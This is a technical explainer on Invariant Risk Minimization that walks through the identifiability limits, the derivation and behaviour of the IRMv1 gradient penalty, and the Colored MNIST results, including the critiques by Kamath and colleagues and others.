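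The family in this example changes direction at θ = 1/4. Kamath and colleagues prove that, for a class of families that cannot do this, almost any two training environments have exactly the same invariant predictors as the whole family. The result requires that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and that the probability of each combination is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. If such a function is constant on a small interval, it is constant everywhere.

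For any group of inputs that a representation might merge, the mean label is a ratio of two analytic functions of θ. If this mean varies at all across the family of environments, the pairs of environments in which it agrees form a set of measure zero. A finite number of inputs allows only a finite number of groups, so the union of these sets also has measure zero. Two environments chosen at random therefore almost never have the same mean label for a group whose mean varies across the family.

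The proof depends on the set of inputs being finite. In the Gaussian example above, the weights on the two unstable features can take any values, so one can choose them after seeing the environments to make the sum agree in both. For infinite sets of inputs, Kamath and colleagues prove transfer only if the training environments fill a region of positive volume in θ, and they don't know whether a finite number of environments could be enough.

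Even with finite inputs, the result assumes that one knows the exact distributions. Suppose α is fixed and β is 0.200 in one environment and 0.201 in the other. The mean labels given X2 are then 0.6·X2 and 0.598·X2, a difference large enough to reject X2 if the distributions are known exactly. With sampled data, it takes about 320,000 examples from each environment just to bring the sampling error down to the size of that difference. The result also depends on the assumption about the family, because nothing in the training data can show that hospitals or countries outside it will follow the same analytic rule.

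Arjovsky and colleagues do not claim a general result here. They tried to formulate a nonlinear version of general position, in which each environment would again remove a degree of freedom, but report that they could not find one they could prove almost always holds.

### Choosing among several invariant predictors

Even if the training environments identify the invariant predictors perfectly, IRM must still choose among them, and it selects the one with the lowest training risk. In the example from Kamath and colleagues with the invariant predictors 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2, IRM makes the wrong choice if θ is negative in training. At θ = −0.1 it selects 0.3·X2, whose risk is only 0.009 lower than that of 0.3·X1, but near θ = 1/3 the risk of 0.3·X2 is 0.03 higher.

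This is consistent with the claim that only a predictor based on Y's parents is invariant across E_all, because the family in the example is much smaller than E_all. If X1 causes the label and X2 depends on both, a valid intervention could replace X2 with pure noise, and 0.3·X2 would no longer be invariant, but the family contains no such environment. X2 could equally well be the cause and X1 the dependent variable. Both readings fit every environment in the family, so the cause cannot be identified from the data. Under either reading, 0.3·X1 has the lower worst-case risk within the family.

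The agreement between causal and out-of-distribution prediction therefore depends on the full range of interventions, including extreme ones such as X2 ← 1,000,000. If the interventions that actually occur cover a narrower range, several predictors can be invariant, and the causal one may not have the lowest worst-case risk. A practitioner who finds an invariant predictor usually cannot tell whether others exist.

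### When pooling the data does as well

IRM can improve on ERM only if invariance requires discarding some of the information in the inputs. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs varies between environments but the mean of Y given all the inputs does not. A representation that keeps every input is then invariant, and its predictor has the lowest possible square loss in every environment. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, IRM and ERM therefore have the same solution. For inputs that appear in no training environment, the data constrain either method's predictions only through the form of the model.

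Covariate shift is a natural assumption when the inputs cause the label. The last part of the IRM paper is a dialogue between two students, Eric and Irma, about how often they do. Irma recalls a lecture in which Bernhard Schölkopf, a researcher on causality, called digit recognition anticausal because the writer first has a digit in mind and the pixels are its effect. Predicting a cause from its effects is unstable, because the relation tends to vary between environments. Eric disagrees about most image classification. People label the pictures after looking at them, so the pixels cause the labels. If annotators everywhere follow much the same rule, the relation between picture and label is stable. Irma concludes that this explains why ERM works so well in supervised learning.

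She then gives cases where the label does not come from the input. A model might have to predict a patient's biopsy result from an X-ray, or one part of an input from another. These problems may be anticausal, and she expects a search for invariance to help with them.

Eric argues that ERM has the right target in the cow-on-the-beach problem and fails only because its data are limited. Arjovsky and colleagues describe an extreme version with n examples and 2n inputs. Y is a million times a combination of the causes X1, and X2 is Y multiplied by another million and by a number that depends on the environment. Predicting Y from X1 therefore requires enormous weights, while predicting it from X2 requires only tiny ones. When several solutions fit the data, common training methods favor small weights, so they rely on X2. Irma and Eric hope that invariance would help here too, but Theorem 9 doesn't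 support this because it assumes that the averages in each environment are known exactly.

The dialogue also covers models that are too simple for the problem. Suppose Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. The only invariant rule proportional to X is then Ŷ = 0, even though X is the sole cause of Y. In such cases, Eric advises reducing the penalty weight and falling back towards ERM. He also defends ERM when some available function predicts perfectly in all environments, because training error is then a sensible guide, but he grants that this would take data from many environments.

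Ahuja, Wang and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on finite samples in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization? A Sample Complexity Perspective* (2021). According to Kamath and colleagues, the paper argues that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the inputs from different environments overlap substantially. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues analysed a version of scalar IRM, in which the classifier is a single multiplier, and let its constraints hold approximately. They bounded the number of samples needed to bring its out-of-distribution risk close to what unlimited data would give. The overlap requirement is restrictive for camera traps, where each location has its own background.

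### Claims that IRM recovers causal features

Some recent work describes IRM's connection to causes as a settled result. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) states in a proposition named "IRM Recovers Causal Features" that any solution to the IRM objective recovers a representation containing all the information in the causal features, provided that the environments are diverse enough. The proposition is not restricted to linear models and does not specify how many environments are needed. Fokoué cites Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper for the proof, but the theorems there are numbered 4, 9 and 10. The closest match is Theorem 9, which covers only linear models, and IRM's inventors say they could not extend it.

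The diversity condition requires the training environments to span the distributions that interventions can produce. If this means covering nearly every intervention, the conclusion becomes much more plausible, but IRM is less necessary. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM or robust optimization should do just as well when the training environments cover the whole space.

Fokoué's supporting theorem also assumes that an invariant feature must be causal. The stable features in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model are a counterexample. The label generates them, and they are invariant because it does so in the same way in every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that one could equally describe the same data with the causal arrow reversed. Fokoué's own example, a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from several hospitals, has the same problem. He writes that IRM would identify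 the anatomical features as causal, but pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray, not the reverse. The shadows may still be the right features to use, and a model that relied on them might transfer well to a new hospital.

Arjovsky and colleagues use the idea of causation loosely, treating invariance as its main feature. They cite the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, as an invariant relation in which it is unclear what causes what. For images, they suppose that causal relations hold between objects in the world, not between pixels, and they describe invariant correlations in pictures as a proxy for those relations.

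## How the two-level problem becomes a gradient penalty

IRMv1 replaces the search for each environment's best classifier with one derivative per environment. Arjovsky and colleagues derive IRMv1 from the exact objective in several steps. Each step makes the problem easier to optimize, and some also weaken the original condition.

### From a constraint to a penalty

The derivation starts by moving the constraint into the objective:

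minimize Σ [ R^e(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e) ] over Φ and w

Here D(w, Φ, e) measures how far w is from optimal on Φ in environment e, and is zero when w is optimal. The weight λ controls how strongly the objective penalizes deviations from optimality. At λ = 0, the objective reduces to ERM.

This step makes the constraint approximate, because at any finite λ a predictor may violate it slightly if that lowers the training risk enough. But it also lets gradient descent pass through representations that the exact constraint forbids, such as X1 + 0.1·X2 in Example 1, where X1 causes Y and X2 is a noisy copy of Y.

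Gradient descent also needs a D that is differentiable in both Φ and w. Arjovsky and colleagues get one by allowing only linear classifiers, so that w is a list of weights and the prediction is w·Φ(x). This is the largest concession in the derivation, because the exact definition compares w with every function of the features. Under square loss, the best weights in environment e then solve the normal equations, which say that the prediction error has an average product of zero with each feature:

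E[ΦΦᵀ]·w = E[ΦY]

If the matrix on the left is invertible, the solution is w_e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹·E[ΦY].

### Measuring the violation

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w_e. Arjovsky and colleagues use Example 1 to show why it fails. Let Φ keep X1 and multiply X2 by a number c, so that Φ = diag(1, c), and let w = (1, 0). The prediction is then X1 whatever c is. But if c is not zero, a better classifier exists, because it can divide the second feature by c and recover X2. At σ² = 10, the best classifier is (1/11, 10/(11c)), and its squared distance from (1, 0) is

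100/121 + 100/(121c²)

This distance is 1.65 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and 8,265 at c = 0.01. At c = 0, the second feature is always zero, so its weight makes no difference. That makes (1, 0) one of the best classifiers, and the distance drops to zero. The penalty therefore grows without limit as Φ approaches the representation that should have the lowest penalty, and gradient descent starting at c = 1 would increase c.

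Arjovsky and colleagues also say that this penalty tends to zero as c becomes large. But the formula gives a limit of 100/121, or about 0.83, because w puts a weight of 1 on X1 while the best weight stays at 1/11. Their objection still holds, since using a larger multiple of X2 always lowers the penalty.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" also reports that regularizing the regression doesn't help. One can check this by adding r times the squared length of the weights to the risk when computing w_e. With r = 0.1, the distance is nearly zero at c = 0, about 23 at c = 0.1 and 1.6 at c = 1. The jump becomes a narrow dip behind a high ridge, and gradient descent from c = 1 still moves away from c = 0. With r = 100, both the ridge and the dip almost disappear, and the distance is 0.83 at c = 0 and 0.88 at c = 1.

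The trouble comes from inverting the matrix, which divides by c. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore measure how badly w violates the normal equations themselves:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]·w − E[ΦY]‖²

In the same example, the first equation holds for every c. The two sides of the second differ by 10c, so D_lin = 100c², which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0. In general, D_lin is a polynomial in w and in the outputs of Φ, and it is zero exactly when w is the best linear classifier. Under the halved square loss, the gradient of the risk with respect to w is E[ΦΦᵀ]·w − E[ΦY], so D_lin is the squared length of this gradient.

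### The rescaling loophole

Unlike the distance, D_lin depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying Φ by γ and dividing w by γ leaves every prediction unchanged, but it multiplies both sides of the normal equations by γ and D_lin by γ². Shrinking γ towards zero therefore drives the penalty towards zero without changing the risk.

In Example 1, the loophole would let ERM's solution avoid almost all of the penalty. That solution puts weights of 1/16 and 15/16 on the two inputs. If Φ leaves the inputs unchanged and w holds these weights, D_lin totals 0.195 across the two training environments. Multiplying the inputs by γ = 0.01 and the weights by 1/γ = 100 lowers the total to 0.00002. No value of λ would prevent this, because the optimizer could always choose a smaller γ.

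Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w. For any invertible map Ψ,

w∘Φ = (w∘Ψ⁻¹)∘(Ψ∘Φ)

so one can transfer part of the work from the classifier to the representation without changing the predictor. For linear classifiers, a suitable Ψ turns any nonzero w into any other nonzero vector of the same length. One can therefore choose a vector w̃ in advance and search only for representations on which w̃ is optimal in every environment. This loses no predictors. It also leaves only Φ to optimize, and shrinking Φ now shrinks the predictions, which the training risk registers. As λ tends to infinity, the solutions tend to those of IRM with linear classifiers.

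Since any nonzero vector will do, one may choose w̃ = (1, 0, …, 0). Only the first feature then affects the prediction. The other features appear only in the penalty, and the optimizer can set them to zero without changing the prediction, so one can drop them. This leaves a representation with a single output and a classifier that multiplies it by 1.0.

When w was a vector, D_lin penalized a representation that kept X2 even if w ignored it. In the example with Φ = diag(1, c), the penalty was 100c² although the prediction was always X1. With a single output, the penalty depends only on the final predictor, so a network that predicts X1 gets a penalty of zero whatever else its earlier layers compute.

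### Theorem 4

A classifier that consists of the number 1.0 seems too simple to test for invariance. Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper shows that for linear predictors it tests as much as a linear classifier of any size. Write the predictor as v·x, where v lists the weights on the inputs, and let ∇R^e(v) be the gradient of its risk with respect to those weights. Suppose each R^e is convex and differentiable. Then one can split v into a matrix Φ and a vector w that is optimal on Φ in every environment exactly when

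v·∇R^e(v) = 0 for every environment e

To prove it, suppose first that such a split exists, so that v = Φᵀw. By the chain rule, the gradient of the risk with respect to w is Φ∇R^e(v), which is zero because w is optimal. Taking its dot product with w gives w·Φ∇R^e(v) = v·∇R^e(v) = 0.

Conversely, suppose v·∇R^e(v) = 0 in every environment. Let Φ be the single row v, so that its only feature is the prediction v·x, and let w = 1. The derivative of R^e(w·v) with respect to w at w = 1 is v·∇R^e(v), which is zero. A convex function is at its minimum wherever its derivative is zero, so w = 1 is optimal in every environment.

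The condition requires only that the gradient in each environment be perpendicular to v, so that lengthening or shortening v would not lower the risk there. The gradient can still be nonzero, which means that better weights exist in that environment. In Example 1, the gradient at v = (1, 0) is (0, −20) in one environment and (0, −40) in the other. Putting some positive weight on X2 would therefore lower the risk in both environments, but changing the weight on X1 alone would not.

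The theorem also describes all the representations that work for a given v. Φ must send every ∇R^e(v) to zero, and everything it sends to zero must be perpendicular to v. In Example 1, this means Φ must discard X2. With more inputs, the same v can have representations of several ranks. The rank matters because Theorem 9 requires fewer environments when it is high. Searching with a single output doesn't rule out high-rank representations.

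Kamath and colleagues extend the comparison to nonlinear representations under square or logistic loss. They prove that scalar classifiers and linear classifiers of any dimension admit the same predictors, and that these include every predictor that is invariant in the exact sense. If w is optimal on Φ among all linear functions, or among all functions, then it is at least as good as any multiple of itself, so multiplying the output by 1 is the best scaling. In the other direction, one can pad a single output with features that are always zero. The scalar test may also admit predictors that are not invariant, because restricting classifiers to linear functions weakens the requirement.

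### The IRMv1 objective

The last step replaces the square loss with a general one. D_lin was the squared gradient of the risk with respect to the classifier, up to a constant, and this quantity makes sense for any differentiable loss. The result is IRMv1:

minimize Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.0

Φ is now the whole predictor. The number w is the dummy classifier, which stays fixed during training and is used only to take the gradient. If Φ has several outputs, such as one score per class, w multiplies them all. Kamath and colleagues describe IRMv1 as a softened version of scalar IRM, which requires the gradient to be exactly zero.

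In words, the penalty asks whether scaling all the outputs up or down by the same factor would lower the risk in a given environment. A positive derivative means that smaller outputs would do better there, and a negative one means that larger outputs would. Under square loss, the derivative is twice the average product of the error and the prediction:

2·E[(Φ(X^e) − Y^e)·Φ(X^e)]

Under the logistic loss, with labels coded as 1 and 0 and p standing for the probability 1/(1 + exp(−Φ(X^e))), it is

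E[(p − Y^e)·Φ(X^e)]

MarrLab's *Trainer IRM*, a documentation page for a software library that includes the method, describes the penalty geometrically, as pushing the representation to be orthogonal to the gradient of the loss. Both formulas fit this description because each averages the product of the output and the slope of the loss at that output.

Suppose a medical test agrees with the diagnosis in 75% of cases in one hospital and 90% in another, and a predictor outputs k after a positive result and −k after a negative one. In a hospital where the test is right with probability a, the derivative is k·(1/(1 + exp(−k)) − a). It is zero only when k is 0 or the log-odds of a, which is log 3 in the first hospital and log 9 in the second. At k = log 3, the penalty is zero in the first hospital and 0.027 in the second. At k = log 9, it is 0.109 in the first and zero in the second. Only k =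 0 makes the penalty zero in both hospitals, so a strong enough penalty makes the predictor ignore the test. If the test were right 75% of the time in both hospitals, k = log 3 would have no penalty.

### The zeros of the penalty in Example 1

Example 1 is small enough to find every linear predictor with zero penalty. Write s for σ². For the rule v1·X1 + v2·X2, the condition in Theorem 4 is

s·(v1² + 2v2² + 2v1v2 − v1 − 2v2) + v2² = 0

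For a single environment, the solutions to this equation form an ellipse through (0, 0) and (1, 0). The ellipse also contains the ordinary regression for that environment, such as (1/11, 10/11) at s = 10, so the penalty achieves little with one environment. With two values of s, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket must be zero. Then v2² must be zero too, which leaves v1² − v1 = 0, so the only solutions are v = (0, 0) and v = (1, 0).

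These are the same two predictors that satisfied IRM's exact constraint, and predicting X1 has the lower training risk. IRMv1 therefore selects the causal predictor in the limit of large λ. Two environments are enough here, although Theorem 9 would require more than three for a rank-1 representation of two inputs.

The two solutions satisfy both equations exactly, but the penalty is a poor measure of how close a predictor is to either one. The ellipse for s = 10 lies inside the one for s = 20 and touches it at the two solutions. Between these points the curves run close together, so a predictor in the gap nearly satisfies both equations while still using X2. ERM's solution, with 15/16 of a unit on X2, has a total penalty of only 0.69 under the ordinary square loss, while the rule Ŷ = ½·X1, which ignores X2, has a penalty of 125.

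For the same reason, the penalty rises very slowly when a predictor near (1, 0) puts a small weight v2 on X2. If v1 adjusts to minimize the penalty, the total penalty is about 0.8·v2⁴, while the training risk falls by roughly 60·v2. The minimizer of IRMv1 is therefore never exactly (1, 0) at a finite λ, and even with λ = 10,000 it puts a weight of about 0.12 on X2. By contrast, D_lin with a vector classifier rose with the square of c.

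### Estimating the penalty from batches

Neural networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, and the penalty needs care here because it squares an average. Let g be the derivative for a single example, so that the penalty is (E[g])². The obvious estimate is to average g over a batch and square the result. But the expected square of an average of b independent examples is

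(E[g])² + Var(g)/b

so this estimate is too high by an amount that depends on the noise. At the causal predictor in Example 1 with σ² = 10, g has a mean of zero and a variance of 400. With a batch of 100 examples, the estimated penalty would average 4 instead of 0, and at σ² = 20 it would average 16. With a large λ, this would favor predictors whose derivatives vary little, including those with small outputs.

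Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by using two independent batches from the same environment. Because the batches are independent, the expected product of their average gradients is the product of the expectations, (E[g])². MarrLab notes that the two batches can be made by splitting one mini-batch in half. The product can be negative, because the two averages may have opposite signs, even though (E[g])² cannot. In the example, two halves of 50 give a product with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, so a single estimate is unreliable and training relies on averaging over many steps.

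The formula printed in the paper differs slightly from this. It pairs the examples of the two batches one to one and sums the products, which gives b times the squared gradient on average. Dividing by b corrects the scale, but in the numerical example the standard deviation would then be 57, because each training example is multiplied by only one other. The paper's code multiplies the two averages instead. When a training step processes a whole environment of many thousands of examples, squaring the derivative adds little bias, and the code for the Colored MNIST experiment does this.

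Training also has to differentiate twice. The program first differentiates the risk with respect to the dummy classifier to obtain the penalty, and then differentiates the penalty with respect to the parameters of the network. It must therefore record how it computed the first derivative. The extra cost is modest, because w acts only on the output. If f is the output for one example and ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss at f, then g = f·ℓ′(f), and its derivative with respect to a parameter θ is

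(ℓ′(f) + f·ℓ″(f)) · ∂f/∂θ

The second derivative is that of the loss, which has a simple formula. The network requires only the ordinary gradient that ERM also uses.

### Starting with a small penalty

IRMv1 is sensitive to where training starts. The usual remedy is a warm-up, which trains with little or no penalty for a while and then raises λ. Example 1 shows why this can help. Neural networks often start with outputs close to zero, and the zero predictor has no penalty. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the total penalty is 2,000·t²(1 − t)² at v = (t, 0), so a barrier separates the two solutions. With λ = 10,000 from the beginning, gradient descent starting near zero stops close to (0.12, −0.06) or (−0.12, 0.06), with a total training risk just below the zero predictor's 60.

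If training instead runs as ERM until it reaches (1/16, 15/16) and λ then jumps to 10,000, gradient descent follows the narrow gap between the two ellipses. The penalty falls as the weight on X2 falls, and the path ends near (0.98, 0.12). The warm-up works here because gradient descent on the penalty moves from the ERM solution towards the causal predictor. This example has only two weights and uses exact risks; in a network, ERM may end at a point from which gradient descent doesn't move towards the causal predictor.

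The paper's description of the algorithm doesn't mention the warm-up. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent re-implementation, includes a request for settings that would make training stable. Its notes then report that the original code trains for a few iterations with a penalty weight of 0 and jumps straight to the final value, rather than raising it gradually. They suggest that the important thing is to start with what is effectively ERM. The Colored MNIST code uses a weight of 1 for the first 190 of 501 steps, which is small enough to have much the same effect, and then raises it to the order of 100,000. After the jump, it divides the whole objective by λ, which keeps the gradients from becoming enormous without changing the minimizer.

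### The paper's short program

An appendix to the IRM paper contains a complete one-page implementation in PyTorch, a Python library that computes derivatives automatically. It solves a version of Example 1 in which X1, Y and X2 each have two components and the target is the sum of the two components of Y. The correct weights on the four inputs are 1 for each component of X1 and 0 for each component of X2.

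The program draws 10,000 examples for each of two environments, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in one and 1 in the other. The representation is a list of four weights, which all start at 1. The dummy classifier is a separate variable set to 1.0. The optimizer updates only the four weights, so the dummy classifier never changes.

At each of 50,000 steps, the program does the following in both environments:

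- It shuffles the examples, so that the two halves of the data differ from step to step.
- It computes the predictions, multiplies them by the dummy and records the squared error of each example separately.
- It averages the errors at even positions and differentiates this average with respect to the dummy, then does the same for the odd positions.
- It multiplies the two derivatives and adds the product to the penalty.

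The program then adds 0.00001 times the total mean error to the total penalty and takes one gradient step on the four weights. This is equivalent to setting λ = 100,000 and dividing the whole objective by λ. There is no warm-up, but the weights don't start near zero either. In a larger project, only the penalty function would be specific to IRM. It takes four lines of code, which probably helps explain why people use IRMv1 rather than the exact objective.

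### Doubts in the original paper

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this derivation. The penalty is not convex, even for linear predictors. Under square loss, each environment's condition describes an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and the admissible predictors lie where all the ellipsoids meet. This intersection can have several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the result depends on the starting point. There may also be too many solutions. Each environment supplies only one equation, so 20 inputs and three environments typically leave a 17-dimensional set of solutions, and the training risk determines which one is selected.

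Arjovsky and colleagues also discuss the null representation, Φ(x) = 0. Multiplying zero by any number gives zero, so every linear classifier is optimal on it and its penalty is zero. But the zero predictor is not invariant in the exact sense unless the mean of Y is zero in every environment, and the penalty misses this because the linear classifier has no constant term. They expect minimizing the training risk to rule out the null representation and, more generally, to drive Φ towards a predictor that no function of its output could improve. They give no proof of this for IRMv1, where the risk competes with a heavily weighted penalty.

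Arjovsky's thesis explains why the test cannot be strengthened simply by taking the gradient with respect to a nonlinear dummy classifier. A zero gradient guarantees that w is optimal only when the risk is a convex function of w. The risk is convex for linear classifiers under square or logistic loss, but generally not for nonlinear ones, where a zero gradient may mark a saddle point, from which the risk falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, if a two-layer classifier multiplies a feature h first by a and then by b, the gradient with respect to both numbers is zero at a = b = 0, however well h predicts Y. Arjovsky calls penalties for nonlinear classifiers a completely open research problem.

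The thesis also shows what a stronger test could achieve. Suppose a binary target Y has a hidden cause H and a hidden binary effect Z, where Z disagrees with Y at a rate that varies between environments, and the input is an invertible mixture of H and Z. Arjovsky states that for almost any two disagreement rates, every representation that elicits an invariant predictor in both environments depends on H alone, and that the one with the lowest risk recovers H. The first claim needs an exception for the product of the stable and unstable features, which is also invariant when binary labels are balanced. More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover IRMv1's gradient condition. The proof compares the mean of Y between environments at every value of the representation, while the gradient condition combines all these values into one average per environment.

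The 2019 paper leaves open whether a non-invariant predictor could have both a low penalty and a low training risk. Kamath and colleagues later found one in a problem with only two binary inputs.

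## The Colored MNIST demonstration

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a task with handwritten digits in two colors, to test IRMv1 on neural networks. Color predicts the label better than the digit does in the training environments, but it usually points to the wrong label in the test environment. The task has since become a standard test for variants of IRM.

### How the task is built

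Each example starts as a grayscale digit from MNIST and goes through three steps:

- The digit determines a preliminary label, which is 0 for digits 0–4 and 1 for digits 5–9.
- A random draw flips this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label y, which the network has to predict.
- A second draw flips y with probability β to choose the color, which is red for 1 and green for 0.

The flip rate β is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Each training environment has 25,000 images, and the test environment has 10,000.

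Colored MNIST has the same causal structure as Example 1, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Here the digit causes the label and the label causes the color. The digit disagrees with the label in 25% of cases in every environment, so it is the stable feature, while the color's rate of disagreement varies. Theorem 9, the guarantee for linear models, does not cover this task because the inputs are images and because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise to it.

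### Why ERM prefers color

A rule that uses only the digit is correct 75% of the time in every environment, because that is how often the first draw does not flip the label. The accuracy of a rule that uses only the color equals how often the second draw does not flip the color, so it is higher than 75% in both training environments and far lower in the test environment.

| | Training, β = 0.2 | Training, β = 0.1 | Test, β = 0.9 |
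|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of following the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of following the color | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Share of conflicts in which the color is right | 57% | 75% | 4% |

The last row shows what a network should do if it can see both the color and the digit. At β = 0.2, the color is right and the digit wrong in 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of images, and the reverse holds in 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%. When the two disagree, the color is therefore right in 20 of every 35 cases. Even a network that reads digits perfectly would guess by color in training and use the digit only to adjust its confidence. Following the color gives an average accuracy of 85% on new images from the two training environments, and no rule can do better.

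In the test environment, the most accurate rule would predict the opposite of the label that the color indicated in training, which gives 90% accuracy. Nothing in the training data supports that rule, so the sensible target is the digit rule's 75% accuracy, the best an invariant predictor can achieve.

To calculate how strong the penalty has to be, suppose the network identifies every digit correctly, so that the image amounts to two binary features. Under the logistic loss, ERM's solution adds 1.73 to the output for red and 1.10 for a high digit, and subtracts the same amounts for green and for a low digit. Its total training risk is 0.709, compared with 1.125 for the best rule that uses only the digit. ERM's outputs are too large at β = 0.2, where color is less reliable than average, and too small at β = 0.1. The derivatives with respect to the dummy classifier are 0.058 and −0.058, so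 the total penalty is only 0.0067. The digit rule has no penalty, but its IRMv1 objective is lower than that of ERM's solution only if λ exceeds about 62. This is one reason λ is so large in practice.

### Network and training

The network is a multilayer perceptron, in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and all but the last set negative results to zero. It receives a reduced image of 14 × 14 pixels with one channel for red and one for green, which makes 392 inputs. *Fishr* (2021), which introduces a related method, gives the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues selected for IRMv1 in a random search of 50 trials:

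- 390 units in each hidden layer
- a learning rate of about 0.00049, with the Adam optimizer
- a penalty of about 0.0011 on the squared weights of the network
- a value of 91,257 for λ after the warm-up

Sources disagree about the network's depth. Kamath and colleagues mention one hidden layer, while *Fishr* describes a three-layer network, which would have two. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) describes a version with 256 units per hidden layer and 166,914 parameters, which fits two hidden layers. With 390 units and a single output, the same design has about 306,000 parameters, or six for every training image, which is enough to memorize many of the flipped labels.

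Training lasts 501 steps. According to *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), it uses full gradient descent, so each step processes all 25,000 images of an environment.

### The 2019 results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained each model ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
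| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best invariant predictor (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |

ERM behaves much as calculated. Its training accuracy is above the 85% ceiling for new images, so it must have memorized some of the random flips. Its test accuracy is higher than the 10% that a pure color rule would score. A network that followed the digit instead of the color in about one in nine of the images where the two conflict would score 17%.

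The grayscale model serves as an oracle because its input contains no color. Its test accuracy is two points below 75%, which corresponds to putting about 4% of the digits in the wrong group. IRMv1 scores six points lower than the oracle. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this difference as slight, but with chance at 50%, IRMv1 achieves 16.9 of the oracle's 23 points above chance. IRMv1 also loses 3.9 points between training and test, while the oracle loses 0.5, so IRMv1 probably still relies on color to some extent. Its test accuracy varies more between runs than that of the other models. But a rise from 17% to 67% is far too large to be random variation, and the network had no information about color beyond the division into two environments.

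### Comparing the environments at each output

Accuracy alone does not show whether a predictor is invariant. Because the network's output h is a single number, Arjovsky and colleagues could check invariance directly by plotting the probability that y = 1 at each value of h, with one curve per environment. For an invariant predictor, the curves coincide. If a model used only color, all red images would get the same h. These images have label 1 in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training environments but in only 10% at test, so the test curve would slope the opposite way from the training curves.

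The curves for IRMv1 were closer together than those for ERM, both in the two training environments and with the test environment included. They still separated at the extremes of h, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that this is because few images have such outputs. If each training environment had 100 images near some extreme value, the observed difference between their label frequencies would have a standard error of about six percentage points, so no method could reliably detect or remove a true difference of five points there.

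More data alone might not make the curves meet, because the penalty averages over all values of h. Some of the curves also had shapes that a linear classifier cannot express, which Arjovsky and colleagues take as a reason to try testing invariance with nonlinear classifiers.

### Tuning on the test environment

The settings for IRMv1 came from a search that used the test environment. According to Kamath and colleagues, the search kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the two training environments and the test environment. Test accuracy is usually the lowest of the three, so this largely amounts to choosing the best test result. The settings for ERM were arbitrary. Tuning IRMv1 on the test environment is a serious flaw in the comparison, because the method is meant for environments with no labelled data.

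To remove the advantage, Kamath and colleagues trained both methods 100 times with different training splits and random settings drawn from the same distribution as in the original search. They used the halved square loss and labels of 1 and −1. Under this loss, the best invariant predictor has a test risk of 0.375, and always predicting zero has a risk of 0.5. IRMv1 did not quite match the best invariant predictor, but its test risk was still much lower than ERM's, so its better performance on this task did not come from the tuning.

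Choosing a single network from these runs was much harder. Kamath and colleagues compared the IRMv1 networks' training objectives at a large fixed λ and picked the network with the lowest. Its test risk was notably worse than if it had always predicted zero. Someone with only the training environments could therefore run a method that usually works and still select a network that fails. Kamath and colleagues add that nobody has a principled way to choose λ.

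The outcome also depends on how the gradient condition is enforced. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results for two versions of Colored MNIST. With an ordinary penalty, IRMv1's training and test logistic losses were all 0.69 on both versions. This is log 2, the loss of a model that gives every image a probability of one half, so training had apparently reached the zero predictor. With an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight on each constraint during training, the training losses fell to 0.62 and 0.17 on the two versions, respectively. The test losses were 0.69 and 0.47, well above the grayscale model's 0.58 and 0.24.

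### How much the color has to vary

Choe and colleagues changed one feature of the task at a time, starting with the difference between the two training values of β. They kept the average at 0.2, so color always predicted the label better than the digit did in training. When the two values are equal, nothing in the data distinguishes the stable feature from the unstable one. With a difference of 0.05 or more, IRMv1 scored above chance, and as the difference grew, its test accuracy approached their grayscale model's 70.6%.

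The size of the penalty helps explain this. At ERM's solution, the two derivatives are equal and opposite, and both are proportional to the difference in β. Halving the difference therefore divides the penalty by four, but a network that stops using color still loses about as much training accuracy. A large λ can compensate if the data are unlimited, but in a finite sample the penalty on ERM's solution may be too small to distinguish from noise.

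When color predicts the label almost perfectly in every environment, β must be close to zero in all of them, so it cannot differ widely between them. This may partly explain why *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, found that IRM's performance can drop sharply when the unstable feature is very strongly linked to the label.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports another early failure with different environments. It ran the original code on its own colored digits, with two colors for each label. One design had four environments, each with a fixed color per label, and another had two environments that mixed the colors 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM in either design, although a grayscale model worked perfectly.

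### When the digit is only roughly stable

In real data, even the best feature may vary a little in how well it predicts the label. Choe and colleagues simulated this by giving the two training environments different rates of label flipping, with an average of 0.25, while keeping β at 0.2 and 0.1. IRMv1's test accuracy was 70.4% when the flipping rates differed by 0.05, up from 66.2% when they were equal. Choe and colleagues don't explain this improvement. Test accuracy was close to 50% at a difference of 0.1, which matches the difference in β, and fell towards ERM's level at larger differences.

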